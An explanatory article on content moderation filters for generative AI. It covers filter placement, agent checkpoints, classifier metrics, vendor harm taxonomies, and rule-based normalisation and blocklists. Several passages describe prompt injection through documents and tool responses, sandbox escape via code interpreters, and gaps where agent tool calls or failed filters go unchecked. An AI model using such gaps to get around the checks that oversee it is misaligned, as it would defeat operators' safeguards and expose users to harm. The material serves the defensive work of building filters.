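# Content moderation classifiers for generative AI

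## What a moderation filter is and where it sits

A moderation filter automatically checks the prompts that people type or upload to a generative AI system and the text, images or other content the system produces in response. It marks whatever breaks a policy, which may come from the company that built the model, the business that runs a chatbot on top of it, or both. Some filters use written rules, such as lists of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, which are trained models that assign content to categories such as hate or self-harm, usually with a score for each. Vendors often call these products "guardrails", a looser word that tends to cover both the check and the action that follows.

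### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy asks its chatbot how many tablets of a painkiller would be too many. The question could come from a careful parent or from someone in danger. The pharmacy's application sends the message to a filter, which returns a score for self-harm and a yes-or-no flag. If the application blocks the message, the model never receives it. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, and the application filters that too. The second check helps because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful answer, and because a request disguised as a story or written in code may be recognisable only once the model has replied.

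The application then shows the answer, replaces it with a stock message, redacts part of it (such as another customer's phone number) or holds it for a person to review. The flag alone does not determine which of these happens, and vendors differ in how much they leave to the application. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* describes a set-up in which the application receives scores for the prompt and the answer together, and the model generates its answer as normal whatever the scores are. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that does the blocking itself. A prompt that crosses the configured limit returns an HTTP 400 error, and a blocked answer normally comes back empty, with a code naming the content filter as the reason. A developer who moved from Microsoft's set-up to OpenAI's without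 adding blocking code would have a filter that flags content but doesn't block it.

An application can wait for the prompt check to finish before it starts the model, or run both at once. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting where starting the model would be costly or risky, and running both in parallel where speed matters more. Checking outputs is harder when an application streams its answers, displaying them piece by piece as the model writes them. Microsoft's filter lets finished segments through until it detects something it should block, so a user may already have read the start of an answer when it is cut off. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the full answer is written, so an application that streams answers and relies on those scores will have shown the whole answer before it can act on them.

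Filters also break down or time out. When Microsoft's filter does, the request still completes, unfiltered, with a success code and an error message in the results. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps the chatbot running, but a developer who doesn't check for the error message won't know which answers were unfiltered. The alternative is failing closed, which stops the request when the filter is unavailable. OpenAI recommends failing closed for AI systems doing authorised cybersecurity work, where an unchecked action could damage a real network.

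### Documents, tools and agents

The simple path has two checkpoints, but many applications need more because the model also receives text from sources other than the user. A chatbot may retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions through software tools, may search the web, query a database or cancel an order. A filter that checks only the user's message would miss prompt injection in a web page or shared file, which is text meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions.

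Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. At the tool call, the filter scans what the agent is about to send, such as the text of an outgoing message. At the tool response, it scans what comes back before the agent stores it. Microsoft says that if the filter finds an injection attack in the response, the agent stops immediately and does not save the malicious text. A blocked tool call also halts the agent until the user sends something new.

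Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. This delay is barely noticeable in a chatbot, but an agent that makes five tool calls passes through twelve checkpoints, which add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in total if they run one after another.

The four checkpoints leave gaps. Microsoft's tool checkpoints are still in preview and work with only eight listed tools, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Bing. A control set on any other tool has no effect. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if a team sets strict checks on the model but gives the agent a guardrail with no tool controls, no filter scans the agent's tool calls. OpenAI's software kit for agents has a similar gap. When several agents pass work along a chain, input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the one that writes the final answer.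 OpenAI therefore tells developers to attach checks to the tool itself. These checks run every time an agent uses the tool and can reject a call before it executes.

For actions that are hard to undo, a person can take the place of the filter. In OpenAI's example, an agent handling customer support tries to cancel an order. The software records the proposed cancellation without carrying it out, saves the state of the conversation, and resumes once a person has approved or rejected the cancellation.

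### Filters and refusals

A chatbot can decline a request without a filter, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other answer. A filter is a separate program that judges text but doesn't write any of the conversation. OpenAI warns that a refusal can also trigger a flag, because an explanation of why the model won't describe a weapon still discusses weapons.

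Trained behaviour is better suited to the pharmacy customer. A model can give the safe dose, mention a helpline and ask whether the person is all right, while a filter can only mark the message. But the business running the chatbot usually did not train the model and cannot easily change what it refuses, though it can change a filter's settings in minutes. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's moderation service, gives this as one reason for building such a filter, since some customers, such as those making educational products, need tighter control than the model provides. A filter also leaves a record of flags, which are easier to count and audit than refusals written in free text.

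The other reason for using both safety training and filters is that each can fail. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI describes training its models to respond safely and then adding classifiers on inputs and outputs, which it calls "defense in depth". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review advised by experts from 30 countries, also describe training as one layer of protection and deployment tools such as classifiers as the next. They report that attackers using prompt injection succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters, but finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

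A second layer helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. If a model wrongly complies with 10% of harmful requests, and a filter misses 10% of the resulting harmful answers, only 1% of the requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the user, provided the failures are unrelated. But an unusual language or an elaborate disguise may well defeat both layers, which would put the combined figure much closer to 10%. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, gets the trained refusals without the developer's hosted filter. Bengio and colleagues note that people have already modified many such models to disable their safeguards.

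### The basic measures

For each category, a classifier produces a confidence score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the content is to belong there. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult can score 0.99 if it is plainly an insult. The filter flags content whose score reaches a threshold, which the operator can often choose.

The table below uses 100 invented messages. Human readers judged 20 of them unwanted and 80 acceptable. The same classifier scored all of them, and only the threshold changes from row to row.

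| Threshold | Unwanted, flagged | Unwanted, not flagged | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, not flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 76 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 50% | 80% |

Take the row for 0.5. The four acceptable messages that the filter flagged are false positives. The eight unwanted messages that it let pass are false negatives. The other terms are ratios of these counts:

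- **Recall** is the share of unwanted content that the filter flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged content that really is unwanted: 12 of 16, or 75%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of acceptable content that the filter flags: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.
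- **Base rate** is the share of all traffic that is unwanted: 20 of 100, or 20%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many harmless items the filter flags by mistake. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 5% while the customer's reviewers find that a quarter of the flagged items they see are harmless.

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 doubles recall and halves precision. F1 is calculated at a single threshold and is 0.57, 0.67 and 0.62 for the three rows. To compare classifiers without picking a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1. One that assigns scores at random gets about the base rate, here 0.20, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing how common unwanted content was in the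 test.

Accuracy, the share of messages that the filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it works. At a threshold of 0.2, the filter classifies 80 of the 100 messages correctly, the same number as a filter that never flags anything. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited the people who labelled their training data. Unwanted examples were so rare that labellers could agree with the auditors almost all the time and still be bad at spotting unwanted content, so the team switched to F1 on selected samples. Real base rates are far below the 20% in the table. Among the user prompts that the team sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful content with threats. Precision drops steeply when unwanted content is that rare.

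### From comment sections to chatbots

These measures and the classifiers behind them are older than chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scored readers' comments for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

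Researchers soon began using Perspective in work on language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate models. It was not well suited to these tasks, because it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw had also normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of toxicity in ordinary traffic. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, and the scores changed. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A threshold chosen for the old version would therefore flag a different set of texts under the new one.

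A more basic problem was that a filter for rude comments that drive people out of a discussion would miss a polite request for help building a weapon. Markov and colleagues wanted to filter model inputs and outputs for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They found that classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic. The public examples were mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while real prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI made the resulting classifier available through its Moderation API.

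Microsoft made a similar change when it moved from Azure Content Moderator to Azure AI Content Safety. The older service gave a yes-or-no verdict for each type of content, such as profanity or adult material. Its classifiers handled only English, and it had a built-in list of terms. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with the newer service, which grades severity, works in many languages and has no built-in list. Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety in October 2023 for both human and AI-generated content, as Visual Studio Magazine reported in *'Azure AI Content Safety' Service Targets Developer Online Environments* (2023).

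Both older services are shutting down. Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, will retire it on March 15, 2027, and directs remaining customers to Azure AI Content Safety.

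## How harm categories are defined

A harm category is a written definition of one kind of unwanted content, and the full set of categories a filter uses is its taxonomy. Every score and error rate in content moderation depends on these definitions. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all publish their taxonomies, which differ enough that the same sentence can fit a category in one but none in another.

### What filters look for

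The oldest target is harmful content, meaning text or images that are objectionable in themselves, such as hate or graphic violence. Another target is help with wrongdoing, which is harder to spot because instructions for laundering money can be polite and dry. A third is attacks on the system. Microsoft divides these into user prompt attacks, in which a user tries to get around the application's instructions or the model's safety training, and document attacks, its name for prompt injection through outside files. Attacks may not mention anything harmful. For example, a hidden instruction to forward someone's inbox to a stranger contains no hate or violence, so a classifier for those categories is unlikely to flag it.

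Other checks depend on who owns the information or what business the operator is in. A filter may look for personal data such as home addresses, a company's confidential files, or copyrighted text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a detector that scans a model's output for known song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web content. An operator may also rule out harmless subjects; a bank, for example, might not want its chatbot to give tax advice.

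The table shows what three taxonomies cover. Llama Guard is Meta's guard model, a language model that judges whether prompts and outputs are safe.

| What the filter looks for | OpenAI's 13 categories | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual, violence | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, self-harm, sexual content, child exploitation, defamation |
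| Help with wrongdoing | Illicit | Only where it falls under one of the four harm categories | Violent, non-violent and sex crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Attacks on the system | None | Prompt Shields, a separate detector | Code interpreter abuse |
| Personal or confidential data | None | Personal data (preview) | Privacy |
| Copyrighted text | None | Protected material, for text and code | Intellectual property |
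| Advice or subjects the operator rules out | None | Custom categories (preview) | Specialised advice, elections, or categories the operator writes |

A company that relied on OpenAI's categories alone would have no check for prompt injection or leaked customer records. No column has a separate category for confidential business information. Next quarter's sales figures, for example, are not personal data, and no vendor could know in advance which figures a customer wants to keep secret.

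### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI's published definitions are one or two sentences each. Several categories have a narrower subcategory, written after a slash, that usually covers a more serious form of the same harm.

| Category | What it covers | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that also involves violence or serious harm | No |
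| hate | Hate based on a protected characteristic, such as race or religion | No |
| hate/threatening | Hate that also involves violence or serious harm to the group | No |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | No |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm, including eating disorders | Yes |
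| self-harm/intent | A speaker saying that they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it | Yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promotion of sexual services | Yes |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | No |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

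Seven of the service's 13 harm categories work only on text. If an application sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for those seven, so a racist cartoon without a caption gets a hate score of 0. A developer could mistake that score for a finding that the image is harmless. Sexual content involving minors is also among the seven, and Microsoft tells customers they cannot use Azure AI Content Safety to detect illegal child exploitation images either.

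The classifier that Markov and colleagues described had eight categories. The five added since are threatening harassment, two categories for illicit content, and separate categories for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions.

### Azure's four categories and their severity levels

Microsoft instead uses four broad categories and grades severity within each. Hate and fairness covers attacks and discriminatory language aimed at a person or group. The sexual category ranges from anatomy and romance to abuse. Violence covers weapons as well as physical harm, and self-harm includes eating disorders. The severity level is the main way to distinguish a medical leaflet from an incitement.

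| | Safe | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Related terms in education, news, history or science | Prejudiced opinions, general expressions of hate, slurs quoted in research or media | Insults, bullying, calling a group inferior, denying the Holocaust | Calls for violence against a group, extremist recruitment, praise of genocide |
| Sexual | Related terms in education or medicine, mentions of romance | Sex scenes in fiction, medical diagnoses, personal experiences that are not very graphic | Explicit descriptions of arousal or activity, adverts for sex toys | Detailed or violent sexual content, solicitation, any sexual abuse of children |
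| Violence | Related terms in history or science, hunting, technical details of guns | Violence in fiction without glorification, personal experiences of violence | Threats, graphic violence, instructions for hurting someone | Terrorist propaganda, recruitment, planning an attack |
| Self-harm | Related terms in education or medicine, accidents, first aid | Suicide in fiction, personal experiences, seeking professional help | Mocking victims, wishing to harm oneself, asking how to do it | Methods of suicide, glorifying it |

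"Safe" content can still contain words associated with the category. Microsoft's example for violence is a thank-you message that ends "You are the bomb!"

Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the guide to the standalone service, describes a finer scale than the four named levels, grading text from 0 to 7 with an example for each number. Customers can also request a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels, so 2 and 3 both become 2. Matching examples in the two guides show that these four numbers correspond to safe, low, medium and high. The classifier uses only the shorter scale for images.

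On the finer scale, level 2 for hate includes favourable statements about an identity group and statements in its defence. This level is one step above "safe", so an operator who blocks everything rated low or higher could, under the written definition, block a message of support.

### MLCommons and Llama Guard

MLCommons is a non-profit association of companies and researchers that develops benchmarks for AI. Its taxonomy is the basis for a test of chatbots rather than for one vendor's filter. The group behind *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) spent ten weeks writing a first version and compared it with 17 others. *AILuminate* (2025), the report on version 1.0, defines 12 hazards:

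- violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas
- intellectual property
- defamation
- nonviolent crimes
- hate
- privacy
- specialised advice
- sexual content

The standard describes acceptable and unacceptable responses for each hazard. For example, a chatbot may describe violent crimes but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. Most of the crime categories use the same wording. Annotators, who label the responses, can therefore judge them by the effect they would have in the world, whereas Azure's definitions start from the subject of the text.

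Annotators also get rules for unclear cases. They judge the response, not the prompt, though the prompt can show what the user wanted. They assume benign intent in ambiguous cases. General knowledge that a search engine would return is normally acceptable, but a response must not help with a crime by supplying obscure or non-public details, even if the user shows no bad intent.

Sexual content and specialised advice form a "contextual" group, which an organisation can leave out if it doesn't apply. For example, an application may be designed to write erotic fiction, which would be a serious failure in one made for children. The other ten categories are meant as a minimum for every general-purpose chatbot.

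NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a developer page for the current Llama Guard, describes the model's categories as based on the MLCommons taxonomy, with the addition of code interpreter abuse, such as trying to break out of the restricted environment in which a chatbot runs code. Llama Guard has 14 categories in total, including a separate one for elections, whereas MLCommons covers voting information under specialised advice.

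Llama Guard and MLCommons define some categories differently even where the names match. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines specialised advice to include any specialised financial, medical or legal advice. MLCommons accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer and a suggestion to consult a professional. If the online pharmacy's chatbot told a customer the safe dose of a painkiller and suggested checking with a pharmacist, the answer would pass under MLCommons but arguably fail under Llama Guard.

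Categories also overlap. The first MLCommons group tried to make its categories mutually exclusive, but a threat to publish someone's home address could be both a crime and a breach of privacy. AILuminate therefore asks annotators only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, and Azure can give one text several labels. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, had three language models sort training examples from finance, medicine and law into 13 harm categories, partly modelled on those of MLCommons, or mark them as harmless. The researchers discarded an example if all three models chose different labels, even if every label was a harm category. This removed 4.8% of the examples they had generated for the three fields. The low figure suggests that the labels are usable, though the models could agree and still be wrong.

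A classifier may also fail to recognise wrongdoing that its definitions cover. Choi and colleagues use the example of a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a cut to an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors. Llama Guard's definition of non-violent crime includes fraud, but a classifier that can't recognise the financial term may treat the request as a question about hair.

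### Topic, intent or instruction

The definition of a harm category can depend on what a text is about, what its author intends to do, or what it would help a reader do. OpenAI's self-harm categories separate these three criteria more clearly than most. A scene in a novel may depict self-harm, a user may say they intend to do it, and a web page may explain how. Each case needs a different response, so an application that received only a general self-harm label could not tell which response to give.

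Separate categories help only if the difference between them appears in the text. A pharmacy customer who asks how many tablets would be too many has not stated an intention, and a classifier could not detect one without the rest of the conversation, however the category is worded.

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) sorts 174 categories from 17 taxonomies and benchmarks by what each definition describes. Egal and Taskin found that 104 describe a model's output, 25 a user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to sort. The output group includes all four of Azure's categories, all 14 of Llama Guard's, all 12 of MLCommons' and 12 of OpenAI's 13. OpenAI's remaining category, self-harm/intent, was the only one they found in a working filter that concerns the user's own safety.

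"Output" is a slightly misleading label because OpenAI and Microsoft apply the same definitions to prompts. These categories are better described as covering the content of a text, whoever wrote it. The finding still holds. A filter built on these categories can flag violence in a message, but it has no label for a message whose author needs help.

### Who counts as a protected group

Hate categories usually cover attacks on people for certain characteristics, which vary by vendor. OpenAI lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. It classes hostility towards any other group as harassment, and gives chess players as an example. Meta's list for Llama Guard also includes serious disease. Of the three, only Microsoft names personal appearance and body size. Its list is open-ended ("isn't limited to") and doesn't name caste or age, although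 its example of medium-severity hate is a statement that old people should not be hired.

Azure classifies an insult about someone's weight as hate, while OpenAI classifies it as harassment. The insult fits none of Llama Guard's definitions unless it counts as a negative stereotype. MLCommons explicitly allows responses that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so a company that wants to stop its chatbot from insulting politicians would need an extra rule.

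Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder case, because the word is the same and the meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares how the written policies of several moderation systems treat them. It reads Llama Guard's hate category as covering content that demeans or dehumanises people, so friendly use within a group should pass. Google's ShieldGemma policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur can be both. OpenAI's definition covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hate, which leaves the classifier to decide whether a given use expresses hate. Microsoft gives a low rating to slurs quoted in research or the media and a medium rating to slurs meant to hurt, but reclaimed use fits neither description.

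### Education, news and fiction

A harm category defined by topic needs exemptions, or it will include textbooks and newspapers. In 2022 Markov and colleagues wrote several into their labelling scheme, which gave separate, acceptable labels to sex education, hate speech quoted for commentary and neutral depictions of violence. They admitted that context would still cause problems, since "I will kill you" counts as violence under their scheme even if a character in a story says it.

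OpenAI's current public definitions keep an explicit exemption only for sex education and wellness. The violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which is flagged with a violence score of 0.86. A film studio would have no use for that flag, even though it is correct under the definition.

Microsoft builds its exemptions into the severity levels. Educational, news, historical and scientific content can be rated safe, and fiction is usually rated only low. But the definitions are inconsistent. For violence, Microsoft lists history under "safe" but historical references to genocide under "medium", even when they don't endorse it. It lists references to forced labour and stalking under "high", with no exception for news reports. Someone who runs a history course or a newspaper archive can't tell from the definitions how the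 filter will treat their material, and would have to test it.

The MLCommons wording needs fewer exemptions because a response that only describes a crime is already acceptable. But annotators then have the difficult task of deciding when a description is detailed enough to enable the crime.

### Confidence and severity

OpenAI returns a confidence score for each category, while Azure returns a severity level, which Microsoft defines by how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. The two measures are not interchangeable, although both can rise as content gets worse.

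OpenAI's classifier might give a crude insult 0.95 for harassment and a veiled threat, such as "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop," 0.40 for threatening harassment (both figures are invented), because its confidence is high for the insult and low for the threat. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag only the insult. A severity scale would rate the insult low and the threat medium, if the classifier detected the threat, so a filter set to medium would flag only the threat. If the classifier missed the threat, the resulting low rating would look the same as a confident one.

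OpenAI's subcategories capture some differences in severity. Markov and colleagues introduced them because a call to kill a whole group has different consequences from a claim that its members are dishonest. But there are only two levels. A text can score 0.9 for both hate and threatening hate, and neither score measures how grave the threat is.

*FanarGuard* (2025), a moderation filter for Arabic, predicts a graded score because its annotators mostly disagreed about how serious a cultural offence was, and seldom about whether there was one. A yes-or-no label would have hidden the disagreement about seriousness. Llama Guard's written answer is only "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories violated.

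Researchers who compare services have to put these outputs on one scale. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, calculated AUPRC from confidence scores where they could. They converted other outputs, such as levels of low, medium and high or whole numbers from 0 to 7, to numerical values. AUPRC measures how well a service ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, so a service that correctly rates a mild insult as mild may score lower for doing so.

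### Five sentences under two schemes

The table below shows where five sentences fall under OpenAI's and Microsoft's written definitions. The placements are based on reading the definitions, not on running the classifiers, which may give different results.

| Sentence | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| "How to shoplift" | Illicit | No clear home |
| "Chess players are pathetic." | Harassment | Hate and fairness, low or medium |
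| "I keep thinking about hurting myself. Where can I get help?" | Possibly self-harm/intent | Self-harm, low |
| "The Nazis murdered six million Jews." | Possibly violence | Violence, safe or medium |
| "My stepfather hit me last night." | Possibly violence | Violence, low |

OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit content, although it reads more like a request for instructions than instructions. Azure's four categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so theft without force falls outside them. An operator using Azure would have to add a category or rely on the model to refuse. Llama Guard covers shoplifting under non-violent crimes, which include property crimes such as burglary.

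OpenAI's definitions make it clear how to classify the chess insult. Under Azure's definitions, it falls under hate and fairness, because that category includes harassment and bullying. Its severity level is uncertain, because Microsoft lists insults under medium but gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low.

Microsoft's guides include a message very similar to the request for help, from someone with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, and rate it low (level 3 of 7). They rate wishes and fantasies about self-harm as medium, so slightly different phrasing could raise the message to that level. OpenAI's intent category requires the speaker to be harming themselves or to intend to. Strictly read, this excludes intrusive thoughts, though a cautious classifier might still give them a high score. An application that blocked everything above "safe" would turn away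 a person asking for support.

The sentence about the Holocaust shows the contradiction in how Microsoft treats history. Under OpenAI's categories, the result depends on whether stating that people died counts as depicting death.

The sentence about the stepfather gets a reasonable label under both schemes, but the label is of little use. Egal and Taskin found no category in any of the 17 taxonomies for a user disclosing that another person is hurting them. In August 2026 they also tested six public chatbots on five short conversations they had written, in which a child hints at harm. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The chatbots did best when the child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused. The test was small and covered chatbots rather than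 filters, and it can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies. Adding a category might not help by itself. Filters usually block flagged messages, which is about the worst thing to do to a child who has just disclosed abuse, and alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is responsible.

### Whose judgements the categories carry

Critics object that a fixed set of categories applies one culture's judgements to everyone who uses the filter. Markov and colleagues, who developed one such taxonomy, acknowledged that much of their data came from a US context and that they had designed the taxonomy to fit it. One of their sexual subcategories depended on what would be illegal, and a footnote explained that this mostly meant under US law. Professional moderators interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) made the same complaint about social media companies, which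 they said treat millions of people as one community with shared values. They also accepted that separate rules for each culture would be harder to run at scale.

Tasawong and colleagues studied where local judgements differ by recruiting annotators in seven Southeast Asian countries. They added a rule that content should suit each country's traditions and regulations. The annotators disagreed more about cultural topics than about general ones. For example, Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticism is not illegal. The researchers gave a third label, "sensitive", to items without a clear majority. A vendor may not be able to fix the problem by adopting a Thai definition of harm, because Thai people don't agree on one.

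The researchers also tested existing filters on English prompts, which separates the effect of culture from that of language. Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.94 on general prompts and 0.57 on requests for content that encouraged people to break local taboos. Part of this gap may come from the test rather than a cultural blind spot. The taboo set had more "sensitive" items, which the researchers counted as safe when they appeared in prompts, and a lower share of harmful items reduces AUPRC. On a balanced set of safe and unsafe prompts that local writers composed about their own countries, the same model reached 0.97. The filter evidently recognises many local harms when the prompt is in English.

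MLCommons deliberately applies the same AILuminate policies to every country, as a common minimum, and leaves regional differences for later versions. It now offers the safety test in French and Chinese as well as English, with the same 12 hazards. Using the same hazards makes results comparable across languages but omits offences that matter in only some places.

Vendors reply that customers can adapt the filters. In *Foundry Safety*, Microsoft invites them to set severity thresholds for their own use case, and it also lets them train a new category from examples of what they want to block. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, and Meta lets them rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions in the prompt.

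Changing a threshold only partly addresses the objection. A customer can block more or less of what Microsoft considers hateful, but can't change how Microsoft ranks it. A threshold also can't make a filter catch disrespect for a monarch if no category covers it. Adding categories addresses more of the objection, but Microsoft's trained custom categories work only in English, which makes them less useful to the customers who most need local rules.

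Rewriting a definition also has limits. Chance and Chang tested whether explicitly defining reclaimed and derogatory use would improve decisions on 300 social media posts labelled by members of the affected communities. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could respond to the new definitions, which changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) says the more usual remedy is to relabel data or retrain the classifier for each new category, and proposes a model that can handle unfamiliar categories without either step.

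Some developers have built filters for a particular country or culture. The FanarGuard team started from chatbot answers that users had reported as out of line with Arabic norms, and focused on questions where Arabic and Western readers would expect different answers. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a filter for Singapore, uses its own taxonomy, with two levels in several categories. Its developers had to map other taxonomies onto it for comparison, which erased some distinctions. For example, OpenAI's separate labels for adult sexual content and sexual content involving minors both became "Sexual (Level 2)". Local filters also reflect cultural judgements, so an Arabic speaker who disagrees with the majority on religion or family life may find FanarGuard's norms no more neutral than OpenAI's.

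## Rule-based filters

The oldest way to turn a policy into a filter is to have a person list the words, patterns or files that usually violate it, and have a program search for them. The list is needed because a computer cannot directly apply a definition such as "harassing language towards any target". The program needs no training data, but it compares characters without regard to their meaning.

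### Normalising the text

A computer treats "Bomb", "bomb" and "bómb" as three different strings, and a Cyrillic "а" as a different character from a Latin "a", although the two look alike on most screens. A filter therefore starts by normalising the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form.

Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation* describes a function that normalizes the text of edits as people submit them. It replaces look-alike characters, collapses doubled letters, deletes symbols and then deletes spaces. A moderation script on Tangled, a code-sharing site, also converts the text to lower case and strips accents. The table shows all these steps applied to a disguised word whose second O is Cyrillic.

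| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original text | BÓОM - B |
| Lower case | bóоm - b |
| Replace look-alikes | bóom - b |
| Strip accents | boom - b |
| Collapse doubled letters | bom - b |
| Delete symbols and spaces | bomb |

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), a published standard, gives a procedure for detecting look-alike strings. For left-to-right text, the procedure splits each accented character into a letter and an accent, removes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with one agreed representative of the characters that resemble it, and then repeats the splitting step. Two strings that give the same result count as confusable, so "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters matches the ordinary spelling. A filter has to put its own list through the same steps, and it has to keep the original message because the result is only for comparison.

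Normalising also creates errors. Davis and Suignard designed their procedure for names such as web addresses, and warn that it may match too much. Removing invisible characters can turn one word into another. In Persian, the words for "a letter" and "names" differ only by an invisible character. Collapsing doubled letters turns "shoot" into "shot", so a pharmacy whose filter listed "shoot" would flag questions about flu shots. Deleting spaces turns "club ombudsman" into "clubombudsman", which contains "bomb".

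Rules can come to depend on these side effects. When Wikipedia's developers considered a change that would preserve spaces, one of them reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, their task tracker, that several filters caught text with spaces between the letters only because an earlier step deleted those spaces. In many cases, the people who wrote the filters probably did not intend this.

### Blocklists, patterns and pairs of words

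A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that a filter searches for in text. The crudest filters match a term anywhere it appears, even inside a longer word. In 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Engineers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

The usual remedy is a regular expression, a pattern that can describe many strings. In most versions of the notation, `\b` stands for a word boundary, the point where a letter or digit meets a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text. The pattern `\bkill\b` matches "kill" but not "skill". It doesn't match "killed" either, so a filter might use `\bkill(s|ed|ing)?\b` to include the common endings. Patterns can also describe a format, such as the 16 digits of a typical payment card number, and the filter can then test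 the number with a checksum.

Matching on word boundaries works badly after a normalising step that removes spaces, since the text then has no boundaries inside it. Some filters therefore check the text twice, with and without spaces. Chinese is written without spaces between words. In July 2011, amid rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, search filters in China blocked the character for his surname. The character also means "river", so searches for the Yangtze failed as well.

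A proximity rule requires two terms to appear near each other. For example, a filter might flag "bomb" only if "make" or "build" occurs within five words of it. This rule flags "How do I make a bomb?" but not "You are the bomb." It also wrongly flags "How do I make a bath bomb?" and "Did the film make money or did it bomb?" The operator can add "bath bomb" to an allowlist, a list of phrases that the filter ignores, but has to think of each phrase or wait for a complaint.

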